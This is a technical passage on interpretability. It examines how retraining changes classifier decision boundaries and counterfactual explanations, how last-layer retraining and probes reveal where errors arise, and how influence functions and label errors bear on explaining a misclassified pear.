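The runs that varied regularisation, the strength of the penalty on large weights, provide better evidence that the boundaries moved. When Gemou and colleagues changed the penalty, the average distance to the boundary changed but accuracy hardly did. Flip rates were lower when the distances were larger. Shrinking all the weights equally would not have changed the distances, so the boundaries must have changed position or direction. But smaller weights also shorten the steps of the search, which may account for part of the drop in flips.

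The researchers also compared their heads with linear support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Heads closer to that solution tended to have higher flip rates and shorter searches. On digits, a head's flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.97 with the difference between its average margin and the support vector machine's.

These results apply to linear heads on frozen encoders. The search stayed in representation space and generated no images, so a successful flip may not correspond to any possible photograph. In their examples, the researchers showed the nearest training image from the target category, but they warn that this image is not a counterfactual. The target was always the runner-up, which may not be the true category. A flip rate measures how many answers a search can change but not which property changes them, so two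 heads could have the same flip rate and give different explanations for every error.

### How far whole networks agree

Retraining the encoder too could change the boundaries more. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues compared whole networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They repeatedly picked three training images, took the plane through them, and classified 2,500 points on it with two networks. Their reproducibility score is the share of points to which both networks assigned the same class.

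With the usual training method, two ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seeds agreed on 84% of the points, although each was about 95% accurate on test photographs. Two small vision transformers agreed on 75%, but they were also only about 75% accurate, so their lower agreement may have little to do with their design. With other training methods, agreement ranged from 80% to 87% for ResNet-18 and from 70% to 75% for the transformers. Wider networks agreed more, while networks barely large enough to fit their training data agreed less, especially when some training labels were wrong.

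Agreement was lower between different families of network, such as convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in the picture, and transformers. Most points on these planes are blends of photographs, so the scores reflect how the networks classify blends more than how they classify real images.

Somepalli and colleagues also examined regions farther from the data by shuffling the pixels of photographs and plotting the networks' classifications on planes through the shuffled images. The regions there were large and nearly uniform, and their category depended on the type of network. One classified all of its random-pixel images as birds, while another classified them as frogs or cars. A counterfactual this far from real photographs could therefore reflect the type of network more than anything it learned about birds or frogs.

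They also found that training one network to copy another's outputs made the two networks' regions more alike in almost every pairing. The non-adversarial rate requires carrying over to such a copy, which is therefore probably easier than carrying over to an independently trained network.

Later work by Paiton and colleagues found that some features of the boundary vary less. Its curvature and its distance from test images were similar across random seeds and architectures. The training method mattered more, since training against adversarial examples made boundaries flatter and farther from the images. But two boundaries can be equally flat and equally far from a test image while lying in different directions from it, and they would then give different explanations.

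The amount of disagreement also depends on how it is counted. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training data or other random choices. The CIFAR-10 networks were all about 86% accurate, yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two networks in a group disagreed. An image counts toward this share even if only one of the 100 networks differs from the rest, so a typical pair disagreed on fewer images. Two networks that are each wrong on 14% of images can disagree on at most 28%. On pictures of clothing, the share with any disagreement was usually below 20%.

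On some tasks, retraining a network changes very few of its answers. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared 50 networks trained separately on a problem in number theory. Their weights were very different, but pairs of networks gave the same answer to 99.2% of test questions on average, and no pair fell below 98.8%.

Apicella and colleagues also compared heat maps from pairs of networks that had given the same answer to the same input. They measured how many of the most important features the two maps shared, and found noticeable differences even between equally accurate models. For tables of measurements, networks that differed in their starting weights shared the fewest features. For images, the source of randomness made less difference. The researchers caution that different heat maps are not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

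Internal explanations are harder to compare when the models have different encoders. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports two CIFAR-10 classifiers with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 whose two-dimensional representations arranged the categories differently. With such different arrangements, a point such as (0.8, 0.4) could represent one category in the first network and another in the second. Comparing explanations requires either making the same change to the photograph given to both networks or fitting a concept vector for the same property in each.

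### Whether counterfactuals survive retraining

Research on credit decisions offers the most direct test, because a rejected applicant may follow advice based on one model and be judged by another when reapplying. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) computed counterfactuals for one network and checked them on 100 networks retrained with different random seeds, using six datasets of financial and medical records. Counterfactuals from methods that looked for the smallest change failed on 9% to 94% of the retrained networks on average, depending on the method and dataset. Those from a method that kept close to real examples failed on 1% to 35%.

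On German credit records, removing just one person from the training set invalidated 41% of the counterfactuals from one method that looks for the smallest change needed to flip a prediction.

Moving farther from the original input didn't reliably reduce failures. The size of the change explained at most 17% of the variation in failures, and usually about 5%. If the boundary is a single flat surface, moving straight past it makes the new answer less likely to fail. But a deep network's boundary has many bends, so moving away from one part of it can bring the input close to another.

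Black and colleagues instead looked for points where the network was confident and its output changed slowly. They proved that retraining only the head can change the network's gradients less at such points, although this doesn't directly limit how many counterfactuals fail. In their tests, which retrained whole networks, this search reduced the failure rate to between 0% and 16%. But the counterfactuals required larger changes to the input. On one set of home-loan records, the failure rate fell from 61% to zero, while the average change became about 15 times as large.

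Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, found that counterfactuals close to real examples were more likely to stay valid under other equally good models. One of their examples suggests why. A method that sought a small change advised a loan applicant who had never been 60 to 89 days late with payments to be that late twice. The method that stayed close to real examples advised no late payments, which is more likely to satisfy any reasonable credit model. But staying close to real examples does not guarantee that a counterfactual will remain valid, as *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) notes from other experiments.

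### Whether an explanation should hold for other models

Gemou and colleagues conclude that counterfactual explanations are brittle tools for auditing models, because retraining only the head can change which flips seem possible. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a related worry about decisions, which Black, Raghavan and Barocas called a "crisis of justifiability". If one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate one would grant it, the applicant can reasonably ask why the lender used the first. Explanations raise the same worry, because a company could train many heads, choose one that doesn't use a sensitive property, and present its explanations as if they described the whole system.

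The opposing view is that an explanation of this model's error need not hold for another model. The original fruit head used taper, even though another head ignores it. Faithful explanations of the same prediction should differ if the two models work differently, although *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that people begin to question whether explanations are faithful when they differ. A method that gave the same explanation for both fruit heads would be wrong about at least one of them.

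The second view seems right about faithfulness, but many people want explanations for purposes that go beyond a single model. Pawelczyk and colleagues distinguish between understanding a model's local boundary and advising someone what to change. Only the advice has to remain valid after the model is updated. An engineer repairing the deployed fruit classifier, or an investigator asking why it made a particular decision last week, needs the boundary that was in use at the time. Variation between models doesn't undermine an explanation based on that boundary, provided someone kept a copy of the model.

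Variation between equally accurate models matters to someone who wants to tell photographers how to avoid the error, since advice such as "show more of the neck" may stop working after the next update. It also matters to anyone who blames the training data, because a fault in the data should affect most models trained on it. Auditors need only one model to check whether that model used a forbidden property, but they need several to check whether a company's training process tends to produce such models.

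Reporting agreement across retrained heads would help to separate these questions, and it takes little time. Once Gemou and colleagues had stored the representations, training a head or running a search typically took minutes. For the pear, one could report the share of heads that make the same error, the range of distances to the boundary, and the share of heads that each proposed change corrects. Both heads here make the error, at distances of 0.2 and 0.1 from their boundaries. Lowering the roundness to 0.54 corrects both, while raising the taper to 0.8 corrects only one. This is a reason to prefer roundness when the explanation has to hold beyond the original head, and examining that head alone could not have provided it.

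Other researchers have proposed similar reports. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing an averaged heat map only with its spread across models, and treating inputs as uncertain when good models disagree on them. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) compares training runs by their whole distribution of logit gaps instead of accuracy. For heads on the same encoder, distances to the boundary are probably easier to compare than logit gaps, because they don't depend on the size of the weights.

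Such a report should still give the deployed head's result separately. If 99 retrained heads relied on roundness and the deployed one relied on taper, "roundness" would be the majority answer but would wrongly explain the deployed model's error. The report should also state what varied between runs. Heads fully trained on the same data with the same penalty would agree almost perfectly because they had all reached the same solution. Resampling the training photographs or changing the penalty is a harder test, and only retraining the encoder can show whether another network would have placed the pear near the apples.

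## Errors whose cause is not the position of the boundary

Retraining the head can move the boundary, but it doesn't change where the encoder places each photograph. Suppose the encoder places a photograph of a tapering variety of apple at (0.8, 0.4), the same point as the pear photographed from below. The head must give both the same label, so any boundary that classifies the pear correctly misclassifies the apple. If four in five of the fruits at that point are apples, the most accurate head labels them all as apples and misclassifies every pear there.

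The photographs may still differ, for example in the speckles on the skin, but the encoder passes only roundness and taper to the head. The boundary may then be as well placed as it can be, and the error comes from where the encoder put the pear. If the photographs showed no difference either, no classifier could tell the fruits apart, and only a picture from another angle would help.

### Retraining the head as a test

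To find out which part causes an error, one can freeze the encoder, fit a new head to better data and check whether the error disappears. Suppose the original training set had no pears seen from below, and no apples lie near (0.8, 0.4). Adding such pears might lower the constant in the gap from −1 to −2.1. The gap at (0.8, 0.4) then falls from 1.0 to −0.1, which corrects the pear, while the typical apple is still classified correctly with a gap of 1.2. In this case, the error came from the boundary's position. If tapering apples also lie at that point, the same change corrects the pears but misclassifies those apples.

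The test therefore needs new photographs of both fruits. If the misclassified pear is added to the training set and its label changes, that proves very little, because a linear head on ResNet-50's 2,048-coordinate representation can give any combination of labels to as many as 2,049 affinely independent points.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed that replacing only the head, a network's last layer, can correct many errors that look like failures of the whole network. In one test, the network classified pictures of land birds and water birds, and about 95% of the training birds had a matching background. Fitting a new head to equal numbers of pictures from each combination of bird and background raised accuracy on the worst combination from 74.9% to 92.9%. In a test on hair colour, where only 1% of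 the training pictures showed blond men, accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and sex rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy on the original mix of pictures fell by about 4 points in both tests, presumably because background and sex usually point to the correct label in that mix.

A network trained only on birds with the matching background had 38.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The encoder had evidently recorded the birds' own features, and the head had given the background too much weight. In another experiment, however, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck, and a new head could not recover the vehicle well when the digit had always predicted the label in training.

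The result also depends on the data used to train the new head. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the balance of groups in the data for the original network and for the new head, while holding the amount of data fixed. The new head did clearly better than ordinary training only when its data were better balanced. So an error that remains after someone retrains the head on the same unbalanced data may not come from the encoder. Hill and colleagues first suspected that neural collapse explained the benefit of a new head, but they found little sign of collapse at the usual length of training.

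A new head can also look more successful than it is. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) used pictures of skin lesions in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. The table gives the share of pictures that each head classified correctly.

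| Lesion | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rose by 21 points on malignant lesions without a patch but fell by 17 on benign ones without a patch, so the average of the two rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The original training set had over seven benign lesions for every malignant one, while the new head's data had equal numbers, so the new head probably just classified more lesions as malignant. That mostly replaces missed malignant lesions with benign lesions misclassified as malignant, as happens when the two categories overlap in the representation.

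Le and colleagues also found neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. They inferred this from activation maps, which they warn may be inaccurate. A new head can give such a neuron more or less weight but can't separate its response to the lesion from its response to the patch.

If retraining fails even with balanced data, the encoder may have lost the distinguishing detail. The detail may also be present in a form that a linear head can't use, because such a head relies on a weighted sum of the coordinates. For example, if a third coordinate for speckles is near 0 or near 1 for apples and near 0.5 for pears, no single threshold on that coordinate separates the fruits, but a small nonlinear network could. There may also be too few examples, or some labels may be wrong. It makes sense to try a nonlinear head, more data and an earlier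 layer before concluding that the encoder lost the detail, and to repeat each test, since equally accurate heads can differ. If a head on an earlier layer succeeds, the later layers must have discarded the detail or made it harder to extract.

### Where multimodal models lose detail

*HumanSightBench* (2026) used 2,876 questions on skills such as reading text and tracking objects, and found that current multimodal language models still have consistent weaknesses on visual questions that people find easy. The answers alone aren't enough to tell which part of a model went wrong. In many of these models, a connector converts the encoder's output into a form accepted by the language model, which then writes the answer.

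In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) fitted new linear heads, called probes, to the output of each part. Their results below are for the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023.

| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe on connector | Written answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 27.3% | 6.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
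| Relative position of objects | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

For breeds and species, the encoder's output clearly contained the detail, and the connector preserved most of it, but the language model did not use it. Chandhok and colleagues suspect the cause was too few training examples, because only 0.17% of the data used to jointly train the connector and language model concerned dog breeds. Using a larger language model only partly solved the problem. The largest version of LLaVA-NeXT, a related model, named 49% of the dog breeds correctly, while a probe on its encoder scored 91%.

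Chandhok and colleagues' own figures suggest that the encoder did not cause the poor results on position, although they blame it. The written answers were better than the probe, and the larger LLaVA-1.5 reached 74%, although its encoder's probe also scored about 50%. A language model without the picture scored 25.6%, so LLaVA-1.5 couldn't have guessed its answers from the wording, and the encoder must have passed on more about position than the probe could find. This is a clear case of a new head failing even though the information was there, probably because the probe used an average over all the places in the picture, which removed much of the information about where things were.

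Newer models show a similar gap between what the encoder captures and what the model answers. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which changing the picture barely affected the answers of the model Qwen3-VL. Probes on the encoders of six models distinguished the changed pictures from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the test on breeds, because a probe can detect that a picture has changed without identifying the detail that a question is about.

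*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models handle a visual detail well when they can attach a familiar word to it. Otherwise they fall back on unreliable descriptions, even when their internal representations still contain the detail. Training on the specific task improved performance, which suggests that the models had the detail but had learned a shortcut through language. Such a model might confuse two pears because it has no word for the difference between their outlines.

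Evidence also suggests that encoders place different pictures too close together. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) uses image pairs that CLIP represents as very similar but that DINO, an image network trained without captions, represents as quite different. In *Same Space or Not* (2026), people looked at four views of a scene and, 97% of the time, found the one that contradicted the others. Picking the view that an encoder represented as least similar to the rest succeeded 17% to 22% of the time across 17 encoders, which is worse than guessing.

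These results show that two inputs can be close together in the representation even when people notice the difference between them at once. But a boundary can still separate close points, such as two fruits at (0.80, 0.40) and (0.80, 0.41), so testing whether the encoder lost the difference requires a probe.

Changes in distance can mislead in the same way. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared each picture's nearest neighbours before and after the connector. In LLaVA and Idefics2, roughly half of the neighbours changed, and searches for birds of the same species became less successful. Qwen2.5-VL's connector changed about 90% of the neighbours, yet the success rate of these searches among the five nearest pictures rose from 11.7% to 26.4%.

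Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) linked overlapping representations to particular errors in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. They found concept vectors for colours and shapes in three open models, then tested them by replacing one concept with another. When they removed the component along the red vector from the representation of each part of a picture and added the same amount along the blue vector, Qwen2.5-VL described a red rose as blue. When searching for an object or comparing colours, the models made more errors or were less confident if the relevant vectors pointed in more similar directions. This may be partly because similar colours are hard to distinguish anyway. The replacement test shows that the vectors affect the answers, but not that their overlap causes the errors.

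### Moving the points instead of the boundary

If the points are in the wrong places, the remedy is to change the encoder. In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a method for rearranging representations to match human judgements of similarity. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) illustrates the problem with pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish as the odd one out, while most vision models choose the cat, apparently because of superficial features such as background colour.

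The millions of human judgements covered only a few thousand pictures, too few for retraining a large network directly. The researchers therefore froze a pretrained network and trained a small adapter on top of it to match the judgements. They then used this combined network to generate humanlike judgements of a million other pictures, a much larger set called AligNet. Finally, they trained other networks on AligNet, this time allowing the whole representation to change.

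The retrained networks agreed with people more often. They were also better at learning a new category from a single picture and at classifying unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

Making a representation agree more with people won't necessarily correct a particular error. After the training, owls and lorries moved farther apart, but a poodle and a golden retriever moved closer together. That matches how people group animals, but it could make dog breeds harder to separate if the encoder also lost some of the differences between them. Similarly, an apple and a pear are both fruit, so a more humanlike representation might place them closer together, and the classifier would then confuse them just as often, although the error would look more natural.

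### Sorting the errors of a star classifier

*Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (*Astronomy & Astrophysics*, 2026) sorts one classifier's errors by what would correct them. The classifier assigned variable stars, whose brightness changes over time, to six types. Its inputs were 12 named quantities from the catalogue of the Gaia space telescope, such as colour and the period of the brightness changes, so it has no learned encoder. It misclassified 157 of 2,700 test stars.

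For each misclassified star, the study looked for quantities more than two standard deviations from the average for its true type, replaced them with that average and checked whether the classifier's answer changed.

| Kind of error | Criterion | Stars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-correctable | Replacing one or two quantities corrects the answer | 58 | 37% |
| Boundary | No single replacement is enough | 85 | 54% |
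| Systematic | The star's values match the wrong type | 14 | 9% |

In one concept-correctable error, a measure of the shape of the star's light curve was 13.1 standard deviations above the average for its type. Replacing that value corrected the classifier's answer, so an astronomer would know which measurement to check first.

But a correctable error doesn't prove that a measurement was wrong, because replacing a value with the true type's average moves the point towards that type whether or not the original value was accurate. For example, the pear discussed below has a roundness of 0.8, which is four standard deviations above the pear average of 0.4 if we again assume a standard deviation of 0.1. Replacing 0.8 with 0.4 lowers the gap from 1.0 to −0.6, so the error would count as concept-correctable even though the fruit really did look that round.

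The label "boundary" needs similar care, because the criterion doesn't measure how far a star is from the boundary. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right about 99.8% of the time with the same 12 quantities, compared with 94.4% for this classifier. At that rate, the forest would make about six errors on the test set, where this classifier made 157. A different boundary could therefore apparently correct nearly all of the errors, including most of the systematic ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, because three of the quantities were missing for half of the stars and the study filled the gaps with constants, which may give a random forest a clue to the type.

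A second version of the classifier had an encoder, which learned to estimate the 12 quantities from the stars' light curves. The classifier was 92.9% accurate with these estimates, though some of them were poor. Adding noise to the estimates lowered accuracy to 52.7%, and replacing the noisy estimates with the true catalogue values raised it only to 68.5%. The head had learned to work with the encoder's estimates, including their errors. Editing a representation to repair an error can therefore produce a wrong answer, even if the edit moves the point to its physically correct position.

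### Which training examples hold the boundary in place

When the boundary is at fault, the next step is to ask why the region extends so far. The nearest training images show what surrounds the pear, but not which examples kept the boundary where it is. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern classifiers in 2017, estimate how an output would change if one training example were removed. For the apple–pear gap, the formula is

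change in gap ≈ (1/n) × g · H⁻¹gᵢ.

Here n is the number of training examples, and gᵢ is the gradient of example i's training loss with respect to the weights. Removing the example moves the weights in a direction that raises its loss. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse determines how far the weights move, which is farther in directions where the average loss curves little. The vector g is the gradient of the pear's gap with respect to the weights, and it converts the movement into a change in the gap. With a linear head, g is the pear's representation plus a 1 for the constant, or (0.8, 0.4, 1).

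For a network with 25 million weights, H would have 625 trillion entries. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) makes the calculation feasible by freezing the encoder, so that only the head's weights can change. It uses the results to reweight the training examples and so improve accuracy on neglected groups. But the calculation leaves out how the examples affected the encoder. It might explain why the boundary passes on one side of (0.8, 0.4), but not why the pear and the tapering apple share that point.

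Representer points, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2018, split the existing gap into contributions from the training examples. Suppose that training the head minimises the average loss plus λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector, and continues until the weights stop changing. For two categories, the gap is then

gap = constant + sum over examples of ±(1 − pᵢ) × (fᵢ · f) / (λn).

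The sign is plus for apples and minus for pears. pᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to example i's own label, and fᵢ · f is the sum of the products of matching coordinates in the example and the new photograph. The table applies this to the pear from below, assuming that the fruit head was trained this way on a set that included the tapering apple. It leaves out the common factor 1/(λn).

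| Training example | 1 − p | Product with the pear from below | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical apple | 0.09 | 0.76 | +0.07 |
| Tapering apple | 0.27 | 0.80 | +0.22 |
| Typical pear | 0.14 | 0.64 | −0.09 |

The tapering apple contributes about three times as much as a typical apple, mostly because the classifier gave its label a lower probability, p, and only slightly because it resembles the pear. Each training example's factor 1 − p is the same for every new photograph, so a few difficult examples may top the list for many unrelated errors. The contributions also don't predict the effect of removing an example, because retraining would change the other examples' probabilities and contributions.

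The direct test is to remove the listed examples, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random. Koh and Liang found that influence functions predicted such changes well for simple linear models. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2020 that the estimates were often poor for deep networks. Bae and colleagues suggested in 2022 that part of the problem is the comparison with a network retrained from scratch, which can end up with quite different weights. They found that influence functions better describe how the existing network changes when it adjusts to the removal while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. In 2025 Ilyas and Engstrom introduced MAGIC, which tracks each example's effect through the whole training run and predicts the results of removal much more accurately, for one fixed training procedure.

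Most of these tests measure changes in loss or in the scores, which may be too small to correct an error. In 2023 Yang, Jain and Wallace instead looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a given prediction, and for simple text classifiers they often found fairly small sets. A flip doesn't mean that the removed examples were faulty. Removing the tapering apples might correct the pear's classification, but they are real apples, and the classifier would then be more likely to misclassify similar apples.

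Neither method can list an example that isn't in the training set. If the apple region reaches (0.8, 0.4) because nobody photographed pears from below, the lists will contain apples, and the real cause will be missing. One can test that explanation by adding such pears and retraining the head, or estimate the effect of adding them by reversing the sign in the influence formula.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

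Some apparent errors are correct predictions scored against a wrong label. In the star study, one of the systematic errors was a star labelled as an eclipsing binary (a pair of stars that pass in front of each other), but its values matched a Cepheid, a type of pulsating star. The label may have been wrong, because labels for eclipsing binaries came from Gaia's own automatic classifier, which is right more than 90% of the time for such types but still makes some mistakes.

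The problem is common in ImageNet, which gives each picture a single label even if it shows several objects. A network that answers "monitor" for a picture of a desk can be marked wrong because the label is "keyboard". In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every mistake that a few of the best networks still made on a version of the test that accepted several labels per picture. The best networks were more than 97% accurate on this version. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes turned out to be correct answers, while about 40% were obviously wrong to the reviewers. They used the obvious mistakes to make a set of 68 pictures that a good classifier should get right.

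A weakness of such reviews is that people who know a network's answer may be inclined to accept it. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had used a different procedure in 2021, in which a program flagged labels that a classifier's predictions contradicted and paid workers then checked the flagged pictures. They estimated that at least 6% of the 50,000 labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong, which is about 3,000 labels. A network with a measured accuracy of 90% on that set is counted as making 5,000 errors, and in principle up to three-fifths of them could be due to the wrong labels.

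In 2023, Peychev and colleagues automated much of the review and applied it to more than 900 networks. Their program separates serious failures from milder cases, such as overlapping categories or an unlabeled second object. The share of serious failures fell as accuracy rose, so labels probably explain a larger share of the errors in better networks.

If an item's label is wrong, any explanation based on the boundary is misleading. If the fruit at (0.8, 0.4) is really a tapering apple that someone labelled a pear, it already lies in the correct region. The nearest boundary point is still 0.2 away, and a search for the responsible property will still return "too round" or "not tapered enough", although the classifier made no error. Checking the label first takes little effort, and showing the reviewer both labels without saying which one came from the classifier reduces the bias towards accepting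 the classifier's answer.

Wrong labels in the training set can also cause real errors by moving the boundary. Suppose someone labelled a typical pear as an apple. The classifier gives that pear only a 14% probability of being an apple, so 1 − p is 0.86, and the example adds 0.86 × 0.64 = 0.55 to the gap of the pear from below. That is about eight times as much as a typical apple adds. A few such labels could extend the apple region over (0.8, 0.4), and correcting them and retraining the head would show whether they did.
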